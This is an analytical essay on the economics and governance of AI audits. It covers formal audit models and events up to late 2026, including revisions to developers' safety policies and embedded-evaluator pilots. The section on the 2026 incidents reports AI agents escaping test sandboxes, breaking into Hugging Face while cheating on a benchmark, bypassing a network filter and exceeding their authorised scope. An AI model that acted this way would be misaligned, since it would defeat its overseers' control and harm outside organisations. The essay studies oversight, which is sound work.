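A simplified case shows why so few audits can be enough. Suppose that a lie gains an agent at most 1, that each future round is worth 1 to it, and that the planner excludes anyone it catches lying. With *n* rounds still to come, an audit probability of 1/*n* is enough to deter lying. Over a programme of 1,000 such rounds, the planner carries out

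1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

audits on average, and over a million rounds it carries out only about 14.4. In this simplified case, audits are rarest at the start, when agents have the most to lose, and become more frequent toward the end.

Dai and colleagues' scheme is more complicated because the planner must learn how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, using data the agents supply. They add a step in which agents can flag estimates that look biased, and they show that flagging them is in the agents' own interest. The number of audits in their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of agents, so the scheme suits long programmes better than programmes with many agents. The planner must also be bound by its rules, because audits of honest agents find nothing and it would otherwise have a reason to stop auditing.

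### Tapering or erosion

An evaluator that checks less over time may be doing so efficiently or letting its standard erode. The reduction is efficient if an evaluator with full commitment would have made it with the same information; otherwise, the standard has eroded.

In the earlier example with 100 auditees, an evaluator without commitment stops auditing when fewer than 10 percent of them are bad. Suppose a good record has reduced the share to 7 percent. With no audits, all 7 bad auditees lie and get approval, causing 7 × 30 = 210 of harm. An evaluator with commitment would prevent all of this harm by auditing a fifth of the 93 "good" reports at 3 each, for a total of about 56.

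Even with commitment, the evaluator would stop once fewer than about 2 percent of auditees were bad, because the audits would then cost more than the harm they prevent. Stopping at 1 percent is therefore efficient tapering, while stopping at 7 percent is erosion. The two look the same to an outsider, because in both cases the evaluator stops auditing after a run of good results.

The number of audits can also be misleading, because it can fall even when a principal is following its best plan. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) studies a principal, such as a medical board overseeing a physician, that designs both the monitoring and its consequences. If the agent must never shirk, the best plan is to monitor less often as time passes without bad news, but to make each check more informative.

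Cetemen and Dilmé's evaluator fails this comparison while it is looking for failing results, because with commitment it would not have weakened the test. It passes the comparison when it approves a developer at once on a belief of 90 percent, because an evaluator with commitment would do the same with the numbers used above.

Commitment can also make an evaluator more lenient. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a principal who checks whether an agent, such as a visa officer, has studied each case and decided it correctly. The principal checks less after each check that confirms good work. If it can commit, it also promises that an agent with a long enough record may eventually stop working and keep its wage. This reverses the ratchet effect, because a good record leads to less work for the agent instead of more. The promise gives the agent more to lose from dismissal, so the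 principal can check less in every round before then.

Without commitment, the principal can't make that promise, because it would rather dismiss an agent that no longer works than keep paying it. If the agent is strongly biased toward one decision, the principal may dismiss it after a run of unchecked decisions in that direction, even though the agent has done everything correctly.

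## 2023 to 2026: formal models of AI audits

Economists built most of the models discussed so far to study taxpayers, factories or sellers. Since 2023, researchers have modelled AI audits directly. They ask how a government should pay auditors, which firms a safety floor should cover, how much of a test to keep secret, and which rules a regulator can enforce. In the four main models, whoever sets the rules announces them in advance and keeps to them.

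### Paying auditors when there is nothing to catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which a government requires AI companies to use private auditors. An auditor can invest in good tests or save the money. Companies can see which it has done, but the government can't. If the government paid every auditor a fixed sum, weak auditors would collect it too, even though their approval reveals no more than the certificates in Lizzeri's first example.

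The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example of the journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), a company that neglects safety works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 percent chance of losing the prize because of a disaster. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and slows it down, while a weak auditor never catches one.

Under the payoff formulas, each company in a race gets 49 if both are safe. If its rival is unsafe, a company with a weak auditor gets 30 by being unsafe too and loses 1 by being safe, so both companies neglect safety. With a good auditor, a company facing an unsafe rival gets 39 by being safe and 25 by being unsafe. Companies therefore learn to be safe only when their auditor is good.

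Companies pay a good auditor 1 less than its testing costs, while a weak auditor breaks even. The table shows what each earns under two reward schemes if the government has 1.2 to spend per company.

| How companies behave | Reward only for catches: good auditor | Reward only for catches: weak auditor | Reward unless the auditor misses something: good auditor | Reward unless the auditor misses something: weak auditor |
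|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour, a good auditor deters that behaviour and so has nothing to catch. Its payoff is -1, compared with 0 for a weak auditor. In the long run, almost no auditor in the simulated market invests in good tests, and companies behave as they would without audits. A larger reward for each catch doesn't help, because a good auditor still has nothing to catch.

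Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that failed to catch an unsafe company. A good auditor then keeps its payment because the companies it audits are safe. The payment must exceed the extra cost of good testing, which is 1 in their model.

This scheme doesn't make every auditor invest. If companies become safe whoever audits them, a weak auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors cut back and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are unsafe whoever audits them, a good auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both companies in a race, which happens 36 percent of the time. A payment above about 2.8 would make good testing worthwhile even in this second case. But Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments also lead to strict audits where the risk is low and society would prefer faster development. The scheme also works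 less well in a market with 10 AI companies than in one with 50, which matters because few companies develop the most advanced systems.

The government has to find out what auditors missed, as the regulator did through back-checks in the Gujarat experiment. If it discovered a weak auditor's failure only half the time, the weak auditor would keep 0.6 on average, compared with 0.2 for a good one. The payment would have to exceed 2 for the good auditor to keep more.

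The government must also keep paying auditors that report nothing, even though it could save money by refusing once they have invested. Bova and colleagues assume that the government will keep paying them.

### A low floor can be worse than none

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a generalist firm that develops an AI model and a specialist firm that then adapts it for a particular use. Either firm can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. Each firm knows the other's costs, and the regulator enforces its minimum safety levels perfectly.

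Suppose that the product earns 1 for each unit of safety, that the firms split this equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is 0.5, and each firm gains

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the law sets a floor that requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.38. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist has to reach 0.38 alone, and it stops there because going further would cost more than it earns. The generalist then gets 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, slightly more than before. The floor has therefore lowered the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.38. Without the floor, the generalist couldn't have gained by investing nothing, because a specialist working alone would have stopped at 0.25.

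The table applies the formulas in Laufer and colleagues to several floors, keeping the revenue split equal.

| Floor | Safety added by the generalist | Safety of the final product | Generalist's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
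| 0.50 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Any floor for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example. If a regulator started with a floor of 0.3 and raised it gradually, safety would fall before it rose. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor for the specialist backfires however the firms split the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

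In the paper's own numerical example, the firms also bargain over how to split the revenue. A safety floor of 0.49 then lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, but it raises the generalist's share of the revenue from 50 to about 88 percent.

Floors for both firms can make everyone better off, as the last row shows. The firms wouldn't reach this outcome by themselves. If the generalist raised its contribution to 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25, since it keeps only half the revenue from any extra work. The floors require both firms to do more, as an enforceable contract would. Laufer and colleagues prove that setting both floors slightly above what the firms would do anyway always benefits both, and they suggest this as a reason some firms call for regulation.

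The floor backfires only if the generalist trusts the regulator to enforce it. With a floor of 0.45, the generalist would stop investing only if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 62.5 percent, because its product would be worth much less if the specialist went unregulated.

Firms may also do the minimum because they know exactly what it is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 80 firms that learn from experience and copy profitable rivals. The simulation isn't specific to AI. Making a fixed rule clearer raised the share of firms just inside the legal limit from 37 to 41 percent. Ordinary updates to the rule slightly reduced harm to consumers but had no reliable effect on this share. A design that randomised where audits applied and checked for actual harm reduced the share to 38 percent without increasing the expected number of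 audits. The simulation uses invented payoffs, so it shows how firms could come to cluster just inside the limit but is not evidence about real firms.

### Keeping part of the test secret

If a developer can't predict a test, it can't aim for the minimum. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator whose benchmark (a set of test tasks) covers only some of the abilities that matter to society. The developer may know of important tasks that the evaluator doesn't, but it wants only a high score.

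If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks and has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that a published list cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out some tasks. They propose that the evaluator draw a task at random from a private pool after the developer submits its system.

Suppose that 60 percent of what matters to society is coding and 40 percent is resistance to misuse, but the evaluator has only coding tasks. If the developer knew which tasks the evaluator had, it would train only for coding. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the task will be about misuse, its best system is also the best one for society, even though the evaluator can't test for misuse. If it thinks the chance is only 5 percent, it will work much less on resistance to misuse. Truong and colleagues show that society's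 loss is at most proportional to the gap between what the developer expects the evaluator to test and what actually matters. Secrecy therefore helps most when a well-informed developer overestimates how much the evaluator can test.

Repeating the audit weakens this advantage, because each published result reveals some of the tasks and the developer gradually works out which abilities the evaluator never tests. In most of the earlier models, it is the evaluator who learns about the auditee.

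Drawing fewer tasks in each round slows this learning but makes the score less accurate. If *k* is the number of tasks drawn per round, σ² is the variance of scores across tasks, and the pool is large, the variance of the average score is about σ²/*k*. After *t* rounds, if the developer started with accurate beliefs about what matters, the upper limit on society's loss is proportional to

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*),

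where *N* is the number of tasks that matter. The table takes *N* = 400 and assumes that the system passes half of all tasks, each of which it can only pass or fail.

| Tasks drawn per round | Standard deviation of the score | Limit on the loss after 25 rounds, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percentage points | 6% |
| 4 | 25 percentage points | 20% |
| 16 | 12.5 percentage points | 50% |

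The evaluator can counter the leak by finding gaps in its benchmark, for instance from reports of failures in use, and adding tasks to fill them. What the developer has learned then goes out of date. Truong and colleagues' rule of thumb for the best number of tasks to draw gives equal weight to the variance and the leak. In the example, an evaluator that renews 10 percent of its benchmark each round should draw three or four tasks, and one that renews 20 percent should draw about five. Scores from so few tasks would be too noisy to compare two similar systems, so an evaluator that needs precise rankings would have to draw more tasks and accept a larger leak.

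Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice benchmark. The simulated evaluator had tasks for only four of eight skills. When the tasks were not renewed, the gap between the developer's choices and society's needs kept growing, and faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With renewal, the gap rose and then shrank. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and seldom renewing them, which Truong and colleagues say is what many benchmarks do by default. They acknowledge that secrecy makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

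Private tests can make evaluation worse if they reward the wrong abilities. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* with a simulation in which language models play the AI developers, a regulator and funders. Replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. One of the three, a clinical reasoning test, mainly measures knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose without any benefit to users. Dave and colleagues chose how the private tests would differ from the public ones, and they say the simulation doesn't predict any real market.

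### Which rules an evaluator can enforce

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider without losing any compliant ones. Each provider knows how its system behaves, but the regulator sees only test results. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences whose value depends on those results.

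Suppose that the fee is 15 and that a licence is worth 250 if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If non-compliant systems pass at most 6 percent of the time, their providers expect at most

0.06 × 250 = 15,

so they have no reason to enter. A compliant provider enters if its chance of passing is above 6 percent. The regulator can therefore screen providers perfectly with a test that many compliant systems fail, as long as providers know their own chances and care only about their average profit.

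The fee has to rise with the value of the licence. If the licence were worth 25,000 and the fee stayed at 15, the test could pass no more than 0.06 percent of non-compliant systems and still deter developers from submitting them. A modest fee would therefore do little to deter a developer that expects very large revenues.

Some rules make perfect screening impossible. Suppose a rule requires a medical chatbot to keep dangerous errors about drugs and about diagnosis each below 10 percent of conversations. A provider has two models that both break the rule. Model A makes drug errors in 16 percent of conversations and diagnosis errors in 2 percent, and model B has the reverse rates. If the provider sends each conversation to A or B at random with equal probability, both error rates are 9 percent, so the combined service complies.

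The average value of a licence to the combined service is halfway between its value to A and its value to B. If neither model alone can recover the fee, the combined service can't either. But an honest provider with a single model whose error rates are both 9 percent would produce the same test results. Any menu that keeps out both A and B therefore also keeps out this compliant provider.

Singh and colleagues prove that perfect screening is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant test-result distributions is closed and convex. Convexity means mixing non-compliant systems always gives another non-compliant system, and closure means the set includes its boundary. A limit on a single error rate meets both conditions. A checklist usually doesn't, because a system that fails any one item is non-compliant, but a mixture of such systems may pass every item.

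A regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but it then loses some compliant providers. It can also replace the checklist with a single measure, such as requiring the chatbot's total error rate to be below 15 percent. A, B and their mixtures would then all fail. The honest provider with two rates of 9 percent would also fail, while a model with 14 percent drug errors and no diagnosis errors would pass.

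Singh and colleagues tested their approach on image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. The simulated regulator wanted to prevent classifiers from relying on the background of the picture. As test results accumulated, the licence for a classifier that tended to do this never became worth more than the fee of 15, while the licence for one trained to rely less on the background reached the maximum of 250.

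Like Silva's commitment scheme, this kind of screening also requires the regulator to keep to its terms after a failed test. Singh and colleagues don't consider renegotiation, so their condition shows which rules a regulator could enforce if it never renegotiated.

### Repetition, hidden types and renegotiation

None of these models combines repeated audits, hidden types and renegotiation. The table includes the two simulations for comparison.

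| Model | Repetition | Hidden information | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | Auditors and companies copy successful peers | The government can't see an auditor's quality | None |
| Laufer and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Truong and colleagues | Repeated tests | Each side may know of tasks the other doesn't | The evaluator can add tasks but keeps its procedure |
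| Singh and colleagues | Test results can accumulate under one licence | The regulator can't see a provider's type | None |
| Dave and colleagues (simulation) | 40 rounds | Nobody can see developers' true capabilities | The regulator can step in without consent |
| He (simulation) | 240 periods | The regulator sees firms' conduct imprecisely | The regulator can change the rules alone |

The models of AI audits can't show whether repeated renegotiation would push standards down to a minimum. The prediction that it would comes from general models such as Hart and Tirole's. In the dynamic testing models, evaluators learn about a hidden type over time, but they change their tests without asking the auditee.

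Dave and colleagues outline a simulation that would come closer to a repeated audit, though they haven't run it. In it, a developer would promise a level of future spending on safety, and the regulator would check several rounds later and penalise a broken promise. The simulation would have to let the two sides agree to relax the promise before the check to cover renegotiation as well.

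## 2023 to December 2026: what has happened to AI audit standards

In the theory, an evaluator sets a standard and an auditee responds to it. Since 2023, AI developers have mostly written the standards for their own systems, and outside evaluators have checked what the developers let them see. The record is short, and some of it is promises that nobody has yet tested, but it shows who could change each standard, what they had learned by then, and whether they raised or lowered it.

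### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

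Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a phrase close to what economists mean by commitment.

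In July 2026, Anthropic issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps a promise to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

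The case that originally worried Anthropic falls between these, with at least one competitor that is close and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case too, but it doesn't promise to.

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. If four competitors have highly capable models and each independently has an 80 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If every developer made such a promise, all of them might stay strict because the others were, or all might relax because one had. Das and colleagues found a similar pair of outcomes among auditees facing a fixed audit budget.

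OpenAI had made a related allowance in April 2025, when it said in its revised Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Coasian dynamics don't explain either change, because no evaluator lowered a demand after a refusal. The developers wrote the standards themselves and could change them without outside approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that appoints some directors. Both companies cited what competitors might do as a reason for the changes, and neither cited audit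 findings.

Anthropic's change would count as erosion only if a developer able to bind itself would have kept the promise. Even that developer might have dropped it if a pause by one company would hand the lead to less careful ones. But Anthropic dropped the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and it alone judged how likely that situation was.

Other revisions have gone in both directions, as the policy's changelog shows.

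| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations after up to six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
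| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Public risk reports every three to six months |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Since February 2026, most of the additions have been disclosure requirements for Anthropic, while the largest cut was to what it must do. The timing of an earlier cut is also suggestive. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards to exclude certain insiders, saying that the threats in question did not justify protection against them. It activated those safeguards for the first time eight days later.

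A developer can also change a standard by redefining when it applies. Anthropic promises an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the overall rate of progress. If effective computing scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows about 81-fold in a year.

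In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a large speed-up from AI does not count as crossing its threshold if other factors slow progress by the same amount. For example, if AI tools doubled the pace of research but chip shortages halved it, the doubling would not count. Anthropic said that the threshold is meant to capture dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. This explanation is plausible, but the company is still deciding when its own duty to seek a review begins.

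### Hiring tools in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no pass mark.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. The search could not show how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered.

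The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance (about 3 percent). The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases (about 53 percent).

This is the clearest evidence that auditees do no more than the minimum required, and many may have done less. It doesn't show a decline, because the requirement stayed the same and compliance was low from the start. The few published audits may also give too favourable a picture, because an employer with a poor result has more reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, much as the developers in the evidence example hid their bad reports.

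### After the incidents of 2026

Requirements rose after AI agents escaped from their tests in 2026. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached outside organisations' real systems from test environments that should have been sealed off.

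OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause covering OpenAI's most capable models, after an agent had bypassed a network filter. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

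In each case, the developer had learned something bad about its own systems and responded by demanding more of them. An evaluator that couldn't commit to a standard in advance would have done the same, so these events show little about whether a strict standard can stay in place after a run of good results. Shelving a model doesn't necessarily mean that the standard rose, since an unchanged standard also blocks a release when a new system does worse on it. The pauses were also self-imposed, so each company could end its own without anyone else's agreement.

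Public authorities can act without the developer's agreement. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a court could impose requirements that OpenAI could not withdraw.

### From a pledge to signed terms

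The boldest move to raise audit standards was a pledge to let outsiders work inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would also have "employee-like access" at his company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control.

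On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the developer time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had apparently softened. Anthropic said the account was not true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

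On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and Goodfire studies the systems' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's pilot, due to start in early December, will last six weeks and cover OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

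This is a large increase over earlier practice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. Apollo's six people would have about 500 working days if they all worked full time for four months.

The pilot is a retreat from the pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, points out a footnote in which the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*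 (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

Restrictions on conversations matter because employees know where problems are likely to be. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

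The move from pledge to pilot resembles a renegotiation, but the evaluators were in a weaker position than the agents in renegotiation models. Unlike Strulovici's agent, they had no earlier contract to fall back on, so an evaluator that rejected OpenAI's terms would have gone without the access OpenAI was offering.

OpenAI may also have replaced a public promise with a weaker one. It said its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge there, and thinks this may be a step back from it. He also welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

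### Who chooses, pays and can replace the auditor

In the Gujarat experiment, the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The table shows who chooses and pays the auditors in several arrangements for auditing AI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who decides whether the work continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring tools | The employer | The employer | The employer, subject to the annual duty |
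| Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Left open | Anthropic, though the trust can request a review |
| Accenture's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, which rules on requests for access |
| White House Accord | Each company | Left open | Each company |
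| European Union evaluations | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission |

Transluce refuses payment for its pilot assessment of OpenAI, which removes the most obvious reason to please the developer, but it still needs access. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has something to lose if OpenAI dislikes its first report. Under the agreement, Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

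Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. For reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company and asks for reviewers whose success doesn't depend entirely on companies like it. But Anthropic says the standards for funding embedded evaluators remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

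Some of the measures under discussion would make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. According to Reuters, the companies may bar people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one client would find it harder to risk losing that client. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, but says established ones control their own conclusions. This gives the least freedom to new evaluators, which might bring a fresh view.

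The White House Accord leaves most of these choices to the companies. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

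- technical controls on each model during training and use,
- an internal team that checks those controls,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent committee of the board.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. A company whose controls are designed to do little could therefore pass, and its auditor would have no shared standard to judge them by.

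Legal requirements are harder to withdraw, though they may also let developers decide the content. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer writes its own. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. That wording alone doesn't show that OpenAI does only the minimum, because a document about legal compliance would naturally describe what the law requires.

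GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This gives developers a possible reason not to volunteer costly safeguards, since the law may later require them to keep those safeguards. That would be a ratchet effect with legislators as the evaluator, but the record contains no evidence that any company has held back for this reason.

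Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A fixed annual date prevents a developer and its auditor from agreeing to skip a year, and a legal duty leaves less room for Coasian dynamics, but neither the date nor the duty determines how thorough each audit will be.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors.

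The European Union gives a public body the most direct power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can't replace this evaluator or withhold its fee. But the Commission isn't committed to using its power to evaluate, so it may still choose to audit rarely.

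### What an audit tells its reader

A certificate for an AI system could come to mean little even if nobody lowers a pass mark. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to prevent this by publishing how much confidence each audit can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system.
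- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an examination of the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted, but auditors do not yet have the methods or organisation to carry it out.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels grade the audit rather than the system, so a system with a clean AAL-1 report may be no more dangerous than one with a clean AAL-2 report. The level indicates how hard it would have been for a problem to stay hidden, which Common Criteria certificates do not show.

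Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1, the lower of the two, matches what the best existing audits already do. It would raise the standard for companies that have had no such audit, but it could become the level at which everyone stops if developers treated it as sufficient. To guard against this, they call for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke auditors' accreditation. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which gives them both experience and an interest in the market they propose.

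Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those change. Otherwise, a developer might earn a good report for one version and cite it in support of the next.

The pilots at OpenAI limit what evaluators may publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi also quotes a condition that Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

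The right to report a refusal is valuable because, without it, readers can't distinguish an assessment that found no serious problem from one whose findings were withheld. Suppose that 40 of every 100 assessments find a serious problem, and that in 20 of those 40 the developer can withhold the evidence needed to report it. Readers then see 80 reports without a serious problem, but 20 of them, or 25 percent, are from assessments that found one.

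Now suppose that evaluators must state when a redaction has affected their conclusions, and that redactions also affect the conclusions of 10 of the 60 assessments that found nothing. Fifty reports then have no warning and no concealed problem. Thirty have a warning, and 20 of those (67 percent) have a concealed problem. Readers now know which reports to distrust, even though the developer has withheld the same evidence.

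Drawing on nine auditing regimes in other industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They cite the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle governance, security and tests that need no internal access.

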